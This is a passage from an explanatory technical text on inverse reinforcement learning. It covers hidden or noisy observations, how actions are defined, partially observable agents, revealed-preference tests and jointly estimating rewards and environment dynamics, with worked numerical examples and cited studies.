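Bogert tested Hidden Data EM in a simulation in which a drone watches a fugitive cross a grid towards one of two possible safe sectors. When foliage hid the column containing both sectors, deleting the hidden states led to large errors, because the features that mattered never appeared in the record. Hidden Data EM did about as well as a simpler method that matches feature totals only in the visible states. With nothing hidden, the simpler method did better, because the trajectories had only five steps and the fugitive often didn't reach its destination, which left Hidden Data EM with no example of an arrival to learn from. But the simpler method requires the same states to be hidden in every trajectory, so it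 can't be used if the drone moves. When the drone did move, Hidden Data EM still improved with more trajectories.

In a second experiment, a person sorted balls into two bins by colour while a motion-capture system tracked the arm. Half the balls were soft clay, standing in for ripe fruit, and the person handled them gently. No sensor measured grip force. The only sign of gentle handling was that grabs and releases took slightly longer on average, though the times overlapped a great deal. A robot arm then sorted 24 balls using the reward each method had inferred.

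| Method | Correctly sorted | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting states with a hidden action | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Matching only the visible part | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Hidden Data EM | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Control with the true grips filled in | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The damage figures are convincing even for so few balls, because 11 of the 12 soft balls were damaged in one case and none in the other. The robot was more likely to drop a ball when it gripped gently, so it would grip gently only if the inferred reward made that worthwhile. However, Bogert had given the algorithm a lot of help. The feature list already included gentle handling for each type of ball, so the algorithm had to infer which balls the person handled gently but not that gentleness might matter. The transition model also specified how grip affects timing.

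### Noisy observations

A noisy record has an entry for every step, but some entries are wrong. Suppose the original two-place agent, whose buttons always work, is tracked by a sensor that reports its place correctly 90% of the time. The agent is at A 80% of the time, so the sensor reports A 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), whatever it reported one step earlier. An observer who treats the readings as correct infers that the agent presses the button leading to A 74% of the time in both places, and estimates the gap between the places as 2.09 instead of 2.77. The check that detected the faulty button misses this error because the log-odds are the same in both places. An observer who knows the sensor's error rate can correct for it.

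*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) applies expectation maximisation to a harder version of this problem. A robot must get past a second robot that patrols a corridor and reach a goal without being seen. The first robot hides in a room while it learns the patrol, so most of the time it can only hear the patroller.

Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a single reading gives a rough idea of where the patroller is. To tell what it is doing, the listener needs to hear how the intensity changes. If the patroller moves in a straight line at a constant speed, the squared distance is a quadratic function of time, and the intensity follows the curve

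f(t) = k / (at² + bt + c).

The listener fits this curve to the readings within each step. An observation model, P(o | s, a), gives the probability of hearing o when the patroller is in state s and takes action a. In the E-step, the probability of a trajectory T given the sounds is proportional to

P(T) × P(o₁ | s₁, a₁) × P(o₂ | s₂, a₂) × …,

where P(T) depends on the transition model and the current estimate of the policy. The M-step then fits the weights as before. Two spots at the same distance can sound the same, but the patroller can't jump from one to the other, so considering whole trajectories rules out many mistakes. The observation model can also combine sensors, and here the listener used its range finder whenever the patroller came into view.

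Shahryari and Doshi compared expectation maximisation with picking the most likely state and action separately for each step, and with attacking at a random time. Each method had ten runs with physical robots, which had 30 minutes to learn the patrol and reach the goal. Expectation maximisation succeeded seven times, the step-by-step method four times and the random attack once. The difference between seven and four is weak evidence, because expectation maximisation would lead by at least that much about 18% of the time if the two methods were equally good. In simulations, expectation maximisation's advantage grew as they added noise.

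The listener could succeed at this task with any reward that fits the behaviour in that corridor, so success doesn't show that the listener found the right one.

Other people and objects in the scene can also produce false observations. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, Bogert and Doshi (2021) simulated a robot arm that sorts onions while a second robot watches it through a camera. A passer-by wears a shirt the same blue as the arm's gripper, somebody walks in front of the camera, and other onions lie nearby. Their model gives each observation a probability of coming from the arm or from one of these sources, and estimates the sources along with the trajectory.

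The algorithm can also use indirect views. Bogert and Doshi put a mirror behind the arm, and the algorithm gradually learned which reflections went with which states, so the mirror could help when something blocked the direct view. With reasonable starting guesses about the source of each observation, the method had very low error after four or more sorted onions. If it started by treating all sources as equally likely, or if the observer picked the most likely state and action at each step, the error didn't fall as the number of onions grew.

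In the uncluttered scene, every method reached zero error after two onions. The successful method also had help that an observer in an unfamiliar place would lack. Bogert and Doshi first used an uncluttered recording to learn what the arm looked like in each state, then reviewed the cluttered recording and listed the sources of false observations by hand.

### What counts as an action?

All these methods start from a list of possible actions. Michael Cohen, who wrote *IRL in General Environments*, remarked that he hadn't seen anyone who presented an idea about inverse reinforcement learning warn that it might fail because the demonstrator's actions are hard to recognise. Steinhardt and Evans do discuss this difficulty at length in an essay on the dangers of using a wrong model of the agent. Their example is a video of two pilots flying a plane. The frames show only part of the situation and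 often jump forward in time, and an important action may be as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod.

Better image recognition would help with the nod, but not with deciding which movements reveal what a person values. If somebody attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what went on in his mind beforehand, which the video doesn't show. An observer who uses a ready-made action classifier accepts its classification of the blow without examining this question. Steinhardt and Evans argue that inverse reinforcement learning can't learn the answer itself, because it never observes the mental processes that connect rewards to actions.

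The list also has to contain only actions the agent could have taken. If the agent can't reach button 2 at A and the observer doesn't know this, the agent's constant presence at A will look like an overwhelming preference for staying.

For a softmax agent, even the number of actions listed matters. Suppose someone labelling a video of the two-place agent counts pressing button 1 with the left hand and with the right hand as separate actions, and each hand makes half the presses of button 1. At A, the log-odds of either action against button 2 are then 0.69 (40% against 20%) instead of 1.39. At B, the log-odds of button 2 against either action are 2.08 (80% against 10%). A reward that depends only on place no longer fits, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

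Records of computer use avoid many of these problems, since the computer can store both what was on the screen and every click. Steinhardt and Evans note that such records leave out people who rarely use computers and reveal little about preferences for physical activities. The records also don't fully establish who acted. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, an essay on what makes human values hard to define, describes an AI system that is trying to learn what its user wants from keyboard input when a cat walks across the keyboard. A filter that removes the cat's typing may also remove something confusing but important that the user typed. Voice recognition would be slightly better, but the essay argues that nothing in the world carries all of a person's output and nothing else.

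One commenter on the essay replied that useful AI systems will need common sense anyway, and that this will be enough to deal with the cat. The author answered that common sense won't help if the system's objective refers to the keyboard itself. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning whenever the observer defines the agent's behaviour as whatever the keyboard records. The algorithm will then fit a reward to the cat's typing too, however good it is at recognising cats.

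The example raises the question of where the agent ends and its environment begins. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action treat the two as cleanly separated. Russell's definition includes the agent's body in the environment model, which suggests drawing the line somewhere inside the body but doesn't specify where. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent gains control over its surroundings.

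The inferred reward can depend on what the observer counts as an action. Suppose that button 2 itself works reliably, but the agent's finger slips on half its attempts to press it, and the agent knows this. The agent again moves from A to B 10% of the time and from B to A 40% of the time. If the observer counts an attempt as the action, the slips are part of the environment, and the log-odds in favour of A are +1.39 in both places. If the observer counts only a completed press, the slips are treated as part of the agent's choices, and the log-odds are +2.20 at A and −0.41 at B. Both descriptions of the finger and the button are accurate, but softmax is an assumption about what the agent chooses, and the agent chooses whether to try, not whether its finger slips.

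## Why does it matter what the agent could perceive?

An agent's limited senses change what it does, while a faulty camera only hides the agent's behaviour from the observer. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* treats these problems separately. Russell's second input concerns the agent's senses, and an observer who leaves it out can mistake ignorance for preference. For example, if a bee fails to notice a full flower, the observer may conclude that the bee didn't want it.

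### Two boxes and a cue

Suppose that one of two closed boxes contains a prize and an agent may open one of them. An empty box is worth nothing to it. The prize is worth L if it is in the left box and R if it is in the right one (the boxes could hold different kinds of food). The agent chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1 and opens the left box 80% of the time, so the left box must have an expected value 1.39 higher than the right one. If p is the agent's probability that the prize is on the left, this means

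pL − (1 − p)R = 1.39.

The observer can count how often the agent opens each box, but those choices depend partly on where the agent thinks the prize is, which in turn depends on what it has perceived. If the agent thinks the prize is equally likely to be in either box, the left prize must be worth 2.77 more than the right one to explain the counts. If a faint smell from the left box has made the agent 90% sure the prize is there, two prizes worth 1.73 each explain the same counts. A left prize worth 1.87 and a right prize worth 3 would explain them too, and the agent would then usually open the left box even though it prefers the right prize.

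Now suppose the cue varies, and when it points right the agent opens the left box only 20% of the time. An observer who has recorded the cue gets a second equation, 0.1L − 0.9R = −1.39, and the only values that fit both equations are 1.73 for each prize. Watching an agent under different beliefs can therefore narrow down its reward, much as watching it in different environments can.

If nobody recorded the cue, and it points to each box equally often, the choices split evenly between the two boxes. The observer may conclude that neither box is more attractive, but cannot infer the size of the prizes, because an agent with no interest in them would also open each box half the time.

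An observer who knows where the prize is can also make the mistake of assuming that the agent knows. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, the agent opens the correct box 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the observer assumed that the agent knew the location, they would infer that the prizes were worth only 1.05. An agent with no cue finds equally valuable prizes half the time however much it wants them, so this observer would conclude that it doesn't want them.

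### Acting on beliefs

The standard model of such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds a set of possible observations, an initial belief b₀ and an observation function to an ordinary Markov decision process. The initial belief gives the probability of each state at the start. The observation function, O(z | s′, a), describes the agent's sensor by giving the probability that the agent perceives z after taking action a and arriving in state s′.

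After each step, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(z | b, a), summed over all states s.

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state before the agent perceives anything. The observation function then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add to 1. For the two boxes, the prize stays where it is, so the sum equals the old belief. A left cue that is 90% reliable raises the agent's probability for the left box from 50% to 90%. A second, independent left cue raises it to 98.8%, while a right cue instead returns it to 50%.

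The belief summarises everything relevant in the agent's past actions and observations. One can therefore treat a POMDP as an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs, with the reward averaged over the possible states:

r(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a), summed over all states s.

To calculate the agent's belief, the observer needs both a record of the agent's observations and the observation function. If the observer knows which way the cue pointed but not how reliable it was, they can infer only the product (2q − 1)u from the agent's choices, where q is the cue's reliability and u is the value of each prize. The product is 1.39 both for a 90% reliable cue with prizes worth 1.73 and for a 60% reliable cue with prizes worth 6.93. An observer who also learns where the prize was can estimate the reliability by counting how often the cue was right.

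Even if we reconstruct the agent's beliefs exactly, potential shaping still leaves its reward function ambiguous. The shaping terms cancel along every sequence of states, so they also cancel when the agent averages over sequences it can't tell apart.

### Recovering the reward from beliefs

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) quoted Russell's three inputs and objected that most later algorithms assumed an omniscient agent. They extended the methods of Ng and Russell and of Abbeel and Ng to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), for an agent that behaves optimally given its beliefs.

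The Tiger problem, one of their test cases, shows what an observer would miss without knowing what the agent could perceive. One of two doors hides a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, the agent is 85% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door would be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After hearing the tiger twice on the same side, it is 97% sure, and opening the other door is worth 6.7 on average. The best plan is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

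With the tiger in the same place, this agent sometimes listens, sometimes opens the safe door and sometimes opens the tiger's door, which it does about 3% of the times it opens a door. A perfect optimiser that could see the tiger would do all three only if they were equally good. An observer who assumed the agent could see the tiger would therefore have to conclude that it was indifferent to being attacked.

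Choi and Kim consider two kinds of data. One is the complete policy, given as a finite-state controller, which is a diagram of nodes and arrows. Each node specifies an action, and each arrow leads to the next node after a particular observation. The Tiger controller has five nodes: one for the start, two for a lead of one on either side, and two for opening the doors. Choi and Kim give dialogue systems as a practical example, since experts may have designed the policy by hand without knowing which reward it serves.

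A fixed controller's value is a linear function of the reward, so comparing the agent's controller with another gives a linear inequality, as in Ng and Russell's method. But an ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, whereas a POMDP has infinitely many, so the observer can't compare the agent's policy with all of them. Choi and Kim compare it only with controllers that differ from it for one step, and only at beliefs the agent actually reaches. Passing these comparisons is necessary for the policy to be optimal, but not sufficient.

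There can still be too many of these comparisons. The Tiger problem has 375, but a maze called Heaven/Hell has about 4.6 × 10¹⁵. Choi and Kim reduced these numbers to 39 and 3,260 by using the witness theorem, a known result about POMDPs, which let them change the arrow for one observation at a time. A linear program then selected the reward that best separated the agent's policy from the alternatives, with a preference for rewards with many zeros. It took 6.2 seconds for Heaven/Hell.

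In the other case the observer has only records of the agent's actions and observations. These records are Russell's first two inputs, and the observer combines them with a known transition model and observation function to reconstruct the agent's belief at every step. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with random weights and computes the best policy for them.
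2. It compares the discounted feature totals that this policy would collect with those the agent collected, averaging each feature over the agent's beliefs.
3. It looks for weights under which the agent's totals are better than those of every policy found so far, by as wide a margin as possible.
4. It computes the best policy for the new weights and repeats the comparison until the margin is negligible or it reaches a set limit on the number of rounds.

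The table shows how well the best policy for each recovered reward scored under the true reward. For the last column, the observer had 2,000 simulated trajectories and a separate weight for nearly every state-action pair.

| Problem | States | Agent's own policy | Reward from the controller | Reward from trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| One-dimensional maze | 4 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
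| Grid of 5 by 5 squares | 25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Rock Sample | 129 | 21.11 | 7.69 | 17.83 |

In Rock Sample, a rover uses a noisy long-range sensor to decide which rocks to collect. The reward recovered from the rover's controller made its policy optimal, but when Choi and Kim solved the problem again with that reward, they got a much worse policy. They suspect the cause was their rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. With trajectories and a compact set of 11 features, the recovered reward gave a policy with a value of 20.05. A variant that compared values instead of feature totals did slightly better with the 11 features (20.84) but failed badly with 1,024 (−26.42), because very different weights can produce almost the same values.

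All these scores come from the environment in which the agent had been acting, so they are weak evidence that the recovered rewards would transfer to another. In the Heaven/Hell problem, for example, the agent doesn't know which end of the maze is heaven until it has visited a priest, so it goes to the priest first. Its true reward is 1 in heaven and −1 in hell, but the reward that Choi and Kim recovered from its controller gives 1 for every move along the agent's route, including the detour to the priest. If somebody moved the priest, an agent with the true reward would look for him in his new place, but one with the recovered reward would still have a reason to walk to the old one.

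The trajectory algorithms spent 79% of their computing time solving POMDPs for their intermediate guesses, and the slowest Rock Sample runs took over eight hours. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021), by Franck Djeumou and colleagues, reports a faster way to solve POMDPs, which outperformed leading solvers on problems with many states and observations.

Choi and Kim's observer must also assume that the agent updates its beliefs with the correct models. If the agent has a false picture of how the world works, the observer needs another method, such as inverse rational control.

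### When nobody recorded what the agent perceived

An analyst watching an enemy radar may know neither what it detected nor how good its sensor is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a method for such cases. Krishnamurthy and Kunal Pattanayak developed it from a test that the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean published in 2015. The test checks whether any combination of sensor and reward could explain the agent's choices.

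The observer must know the true state on every occasion, such as which box contained the prize, and how often the agent chose each action in each state. This information must come from at least two environments with different rewards, whereas Cao and colleagues' environments shared one reward. The agent's prior belief and the effort that each level of attention takes must be the same in all the environments observed. In each one, the agent is assumed to choose how closely to look by weighing better decisions against the effort of looking, and then to take the best action given what it has seen.

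Such an agent satisfies two sets of inequalities. The first is called "no improving action switches":

Σ p(x | a) [r(x, a′) − r(x, a)] ≤ 0, summed over all states x, for every pair of actions a and a′.

Here p(x | a) is the probability that the true state was x, given that the agent chose a. Suppose the two-box agent finds the prize 74% of the time, whichever box it opens. When it opens the left box, that choice must be at least as good as opening the right one, so 0.74L ≥ 0.26R, where L and R are the values of the left and right prizes. Likewise, when it opens the right box, 0.74R ≥ 0.26L. The observer learns that neither prize is worth more than about 2.8 times as much as the other.

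The second set, "no improving attention cycles", compares environments. Suppose the prizes in both boxes are worth 1 to the agent in one environment and 2 in another, and its accuracy rises from 74% to 90%. Looking more closely in the first environment would have gained the agent 0.16, but it didn't, so the cost of the extra attention must be at least 0.16. In the second environment it did look more closely, so the cost is at most 0.16 × 2 = 0.32. If the agent had instead become less accurate when the prizes grew, no cost of attention could explain its behaviour, and it would fail the test.

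The inequalities have a solution if and only if some agent of this kind would behave exactly as observed. Solving them gives the observer a set of rewards and attention costs that all explain the data equally well, and Krishnamurthy advises against picking a single point from this set.

The set can be very large. With two boxes, two environments and no prior knowledge of the rewards, there are ten unknowns and only six inequalities. A constant reward with no attention cost satisfies them all, whatever the data, so without further restrictions every agent passes. Krishnamurthy suggests requiring each inequality to hold by some positive margin. An agent then fails if it opens boxes without regard to where the prize is, because its two actions follow from the same information and each would have to be strictly better than the other. The size of the margin matters only if the rewards have a limit,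 as with the gap in Ng and Russell's linear program. Knowing either the rewards or the attention costs from another source restricts the set much more.

The test also attributes every mistake to perception. The original two-box agent had a 90% reliable cue and sometimes chose the worse box anyway, but the test would describe it as an agent with a 74% reliable sensor that never chooses wrongly. If the agent chooses by softmax, many other combinations of cue reliability and prize value also produce 74% correct choices. The prizes would be worth 1.05 if the cue were perfectly reliable, 1.73 if it were 90% reliable and 7.78 if it were 75% reliable. Data on the choices and the true states can't distinguish between these explanations.

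Knowing the possible sensors helps, and Krishnamurthy describes a version of the test for this case. For each sensor, it checks whether a fixed rule assigning one action to each observation would produce the recorded choices. If the two locations are equally likely and the sensor gives a single cue that is 90% reliable, such a rule finds the prize 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, so a success rate of 74% rules this sensor out. That conclusion would be wrong for the original agent, which has this sensor.

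*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (2020) applies the same inequalities to agents that keep gathering evidence until they decide to stop. The paper notes that, unlike Choi and Kim's approach, its own doesn't require the observer to know the agent's dynamics or assume that the agent's policy is optimal. The observer can treat the whole period of gathering evidence as one observation from a more complicated sensor, and so doesn't need to know how long it lasted. In a search for a hidden object, the observer needs only the average number of times the agent looked in each place, for each true location, to work out which search costs would make the agent's behaviour optimal.

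The theory assumes the observer has seen infinitely many trials. With a finite record, an optimal agent may fail the test by chance, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy have derived bounds on the probability of this error. Krishnamurthy also reports that the commenting behaviour of groups of YouTube users passed the test and that the resulting predictions were remarkably accurate. The predictions are stronger evidence than the pass itself, because the test can be easy to pass.

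### Errors in the sensor model

Most observers will know only roughly how the agent's sensor works. Suppose the agent follows a recorded cue 80% of the time. The observer believes the cue is 90% reliable, but it is actually 80% reliable, and the agent knows this. The observer would then estimate each prize at 1.73, when the true value is 2.31. In a longer task, each of the agent's beliefs depends on the previous one, so such errors could build up.

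*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, June 2026) bounds the damage from an inexact model. Its data are comparisons between pairs of recorded trajectories, rather than an agent's choices of action. Someone says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the probability of choosing each one follows the softmax formula for the two total rewards. The observer reconstructs the beliefs along each trajectory using a model whose transition probabilities and observation function may both be wrong, then fits the reward to these beliefs.

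The first part of the bound limits the average error in the belief after t steps to

(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α) × B[δ_O + (3 − 2κ_O)δ_P/2].

B limits the size of the features that define the model, and δ_O and δ_P are the errors in the parameters of the observation function and the transition model. The expression after the multiplication sign is the new error that each step can add. The fraction describes how earlier errors carry over, and the number α is given by

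α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O).

The number κ_P is the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states from any two states, and κ_O is the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations. Both lie between 0 and 1. If α is below 1, earlier errors shrink over time, and the total error never exceeds the one-step error divided by 1 − α. This part of the bound covers only errors in reconstructing beliefs, so it also applies to an observer who uses Choi and Kim's trajectory method.

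The condition on α is hard to meet. A cue that is 90% reliable gives κ_O = 0.2, so κ_P has to exceed 0.71. If the prize switches boxes at random between steps, the probability of a switch must be between about 35% and 65%. The theorem gives no guarantee if the prize stays where it is. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be stricter than necessary when states change slowly or almost predictably.

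The second part of the bound splits the error in the reward into a statistical term and a term caused by wrong beliefs. With N comparisons, the statistical term shrinks like 1/√N. If the average belief error is ε, the other term is of order √ε, and more comparisons don't reduce it. To halve that term, the observer has to cut the belief error to about a quarter. The bound is an upper limit, so a real observer's error may be smaller.

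The limit also becomes very loose for long trajectories, because its statistical part contains a factor that grows exponentially with trajectory length. With the settings from Zolnouri and Cayci's simulation, extending trajectories from 10 steps to 100 would multiply that factor by about 50 million.

The simulation used 20 states, five features and up to 50,000 comparisons. The error fell as the number of comparisons grew and was generally larger when the beliefs were less accurate. Zolnouri and Cayci added belief errors of a chosen size instead of running a faulty model, so they tested only the step from beliefs to rewards in this experiment. They tested how belief errors accumulate in a separate experiment.

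An observer may be able to correct their model of the environment from the agent's behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* (Makino, 2012) showed that an expert's choices carry information about an uncertain environment if the expert knows the true model and acts optimally. For example, if a skilled agent ignores a cue, the cue is probably unreliable. But the observer cannot then use the same choices as independent evidence of what the agent wants.

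### When the agent sees more than the observer

The unrecorded cue is an example of what Djeumou and colleagues call information asymmetry between the expert and the learner. Rust's choice model allows for such cues, but it assumes that whatever only the agent perceives is drawn at random on each occasion, independently of earlier draws and of anything the observer has recorded. A cue that persists or is correlated with a recorded variable violates this assumption.

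An observer who can't see a cue can still detect it from the agent's choices if it lasts for more than one choice. Suppose each cue applies to two openings, and the agent doesn't learn what was in the first box before it chooses again. The agent opens the left box half the time overall, but its two choices match in 68% of the pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% if there were no cue. If the observer can assume that the cue points each way equally often and that the agent follows left and right cues at the same rate, the observer can work out from the 68% that this rate is 80%. Without these assumptions, there are three unknowns (how often the cue points left, how often the agent follows a left cue and how often it follows a right cue), and the observer needs at least three openings per cue.

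An unrecorded cue that is correlated with a recorded variable is more misleading, because it leads the observer to infer a false preference. Suppose a lamp in the next room, which the agent can't see, is on in 90% of the trials where the cue points left and in 10% of those where it points right. The agent opens the left box 74% of the time when the lamp is on and 26% of the time when it is off. An observer who records the lamp but not the cue will infer that the agent values the left prize more when the lamp is on. If the observer then switches the lamp on in every trial, the agent will open each box half the time.

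Statisticians call this confounding, and a longer record doesn't remove it. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim, 2020) uses a diagram of which variables influence which to derive a condition that shows whether a learner can match an expert who perceives more. Roughly, the learner needs recorded variables that account for every hidden influence shared by the expert's action and the outcome. The two-box learner has none that account for the cue, which is related to both the agent's choice and the location of the prize. A perfect copy of the agent's 50% habit finds the prize half the time, while the agent finds it 74% of the time.

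Knowing the agent's reward wouldn't help this learner either, as long as the learner has no cue of its own. A learner with a different sensor would benefit, because it could combine the reward with its own beliefs. But an observer can infer the size of that reward from the agent's choices only if the observer can find out what the agent perceived.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing at random which way the cue points and recording the choice. The cue's direction then has no systematic relation to the lamp or anything else that was already there. An observer of a wild bee or a driver in traffic usually has to rely on whatever cues are present and guess which of them the agent noticed.

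## What if the environment model is missing or wrong?

What an agent's action reveals about its wants depends on where the action leads and where the alternatives would have led. Suppose a bee can visit a red flower, whose nectar is worth 10 to it, or a blue flower, whose nectar is worth 6. Other insects empty the red flower half the time, so a visit there is worth only 5 on average. A bee that chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1 will pick the blue flower 73% of the time. An observer who thinks both flowers are always full will conclude that the blue nectar is worth 1 more to the bee than the red, when it is actually worth 4 less.

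The bee knows how often the red flower is empty, and only the observer is mistaken. The same is true of every agent in this section. An agent that misjudges its own environment poses a different problem.

### One set of button presses, several models

Suppose the two-place agent cares only about place, and the observer has recorded it pressing button 1 at A and button 2 at B, each 80% of the time. Let x be the probability that button 2 works. In either place, pressing the button that favours A rather than the other one raises the probability of being at A next by x. The difference in Q between the buttons is therefore 0.5x[V(A) − V(B)]. Given the 80% frequencies, this difference equals 1.39, so V(A) − V(B) = 2.77/x.

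Part of this difference in value comes from the button's failures, because an agent at A is more likely to be at A on the next step too. Removing that part leaves the difference in reward:

R(A) − R(B) = 1.39(1 + 1/x).

This gives the earlier gap of 4.16 for a button that works half the time, and a larger one for a less reliable button.

| What the observer believes | Inferred gap between A and B |
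|---|---|
| Button 2 always works | 2.77 |
| Button 2 works 90% of the time | 2.93 |
| Button 2 works half the time | 4.16 |
| Button 2 works 10% of the time | 15.25 |
| The two buttons are reversed | −2.77 |

In the last row, the observer thinks button 1 moves the agent and button 2 keeps it in place. The agent then seems to be trying to leave A and stay at B, so the inferred preference is backwards. Anyone who used this result to help the agent would keep it in the place it likes less.

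Each of the five rewards exactly reproduces the button presses when combined with the model used to infer it, so a good fit doesn't show which model is right. But the models can lead to different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose button 2 works half the time and somebody repairs it. The agent, whose true gap is 4.16, will now press button 1 at A 89% of the time. An observer who thought the button had always worked will still expect 80%.

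An observer who recorded places as well as presses could spot the reversed buttons, because they would see the agent press button 1 at A and stay there. They would miss the mistake only if they took the model from another source, such as a wiring diagram, and didn't check it against the record. An observer who recorded only the places would mislabel every press but still infer the correct gap of 2.77, because they would still see an agent that stays at A and leaves B.

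### Estimating the model from the agent's record

The observer can estimate the environment model by counting how often each action led to each next state. In a record with 25 visits to A and six to B, the two-place agent presses button 2 about ten times. If the button works half the time in both places, the estimate of how often it works has a standard error of 16 percentage points. An estimate one standard error too high gives a gap of 3.5, and an estimate one standard error too low gives a gap of 5.4, even if the observer knows the agent's policy exactly.

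The agent's record is also a biased source of data about the environment. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, point out that an expert demonstrates only desired behaviour in desired states, which is often too little to estimate an accurate transition model. The stronger the agent's preference, the fewer examples the record contains of the alternatives. If an agent presses button 2 on 1% of its visits to A, 1,000 visits provide ten examples of what the button does, while pressing buttons at random would provide 500. If the button works half the time, the standard error of its estimated success rate would be 16 percentage points with ten examples and 2 with 500.

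The flawless agent that starts at A never presses button 2. If the button leads to B, this shows that B is no better than A. If the button does nothing, the record looks the same but shows no preference, so the observer needs to learn what the button does from another source.

### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

Herman and colleagues argue that the choices themselves contain information about the dynamics, because the agent took the dynamics into account when it chose. Their method looks for the reward and transition model that maximise

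Σ [log π(aₜ | sₜ) + log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)], summed over all recorded steps.

The first term measures how well the reward and the dynamics together explain the agent's choices, and the second measures how well the dynamics explain what happened after those choices. The full method has separate parameters for the real dynamics and the agent's beliefs about them. If those beliefs are correct, the same transition model appears in both terms.

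For a softmax agent, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It makes a first estimate of the dynamics by counting the recorded transitions.
2. It computes Q and the policy for the current reward and dynamics.
3. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect Q, both immediately and through the value of later states.
4. It adjusts all the parameters in the direction that makes the record more probable, then returns to step 2 until they settle.

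Choices can reveal something about a transition that nobody has observed. Suppose the two-place agent has a third button at A, and in 100 visits it presses button 1 eighty times, button 2 twenty times and button 3 never. If the reward depends only on place, button 3 almost certainly can lead somewhere worse than B, because the agent would press it at least as often as button 2 if it led only to A or B. But the observer can't tell whether button 3 always leads somewhere bad or occasionally leads somewhere terrible. If the reward may also depend on the button pressed, the agent may just dislike pressing button 3.

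With only the original two buttons, joint estimation adds nothing. The first term can be equally high for any reliability x, because a change in the gap in the formula can offset a change in x. Only the second term distinguishes between values of x, so the best estimate is again the fraction of presses that worked.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same trade-off in large problems. The dynamics it fits represent the agent's own beliefs about the environment. A simple method that estimates the reward and dynamics together raises the reward for what follows the expert's actions, but also shifts the fitted dynamics so that those actions seem to lead to more valuable states. It does the opposite for the actions the learner would take. Unless something else constrains the reward and the dynamics, the method can't distinguish a high reward from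 overly optimistic dynamics.

If the agent's beliefs are correct, recorded transitions provide such a constraint wherever there are enough of them. A neural network trained on the record to predict the next state, often called a world model, also predicts the results of actions the agent never took. Those predictions can't be checked against the record, so an observer who relies on them needs extra data on these actions or a reason to trust the network's extrapolation.

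Herman and colleagues prove that their calculation of the gradient in step 3 converges, but this doesn't guarantee that the search ends at the true reward. They tested joint estimation on an artificial decision problem and on a task where the reward had to transfer, and report that it made both rewards and transition models more accurate and used data more efficiently. They also cite Golub and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that knowing the reward helps to estimate the dynamics.

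### Methods that don't use an explicit model

Reinforcement learning has long been able to find good behaviour without a table of transition probabilities. In Q-learning, the learner takes an action, sees which state follows, and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards

r(s, a) + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′,

where s′ is the state that actually followed. The environment itself supplies the next states, so the learner never has to know their probabilities. As Rawat and Rust explain, however, convergence to the correct values requires the learner to sample every combination of state and action again and again. For the rarest combinations, the agent's record may contain only a few examples.

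Model-free methods get the missing examples by acting in the environment or a simulator. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Abdeslam Boularias and colleagues introduced in 2011, generates trajectories with a known policy, such as pressing buttons at random. It then weights each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the candidate reward to its probability under the sampling policy. Each probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same in both, so they cancel in the ratio. For example, if a trajectory includes one failed press of a button that works half the time, both probabilities contain a factor of 0.5, which the observer doesn't need to know.

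This cancellation requires trajectories from the agent's real environment or an accurate copy of it. If the observer samples them in a simulator where button 2 never fails, the simulator's dynamics affect the inference. A softmax observer who fits the 80% frequencies there will again get a gap of 2.77 instead of 4.16.

Random trajectories may also miss the relevant behaviour, since a robot that moves its joints at random will hardly ever pour a glass of water. Guided cost learning (2016) therefore keeps retraining the sampling policy to seek high reward under the current estimate. This concentrates the samples on behaviour that the estimate favours, but the robot still has to carry out that behaviour to produce them.

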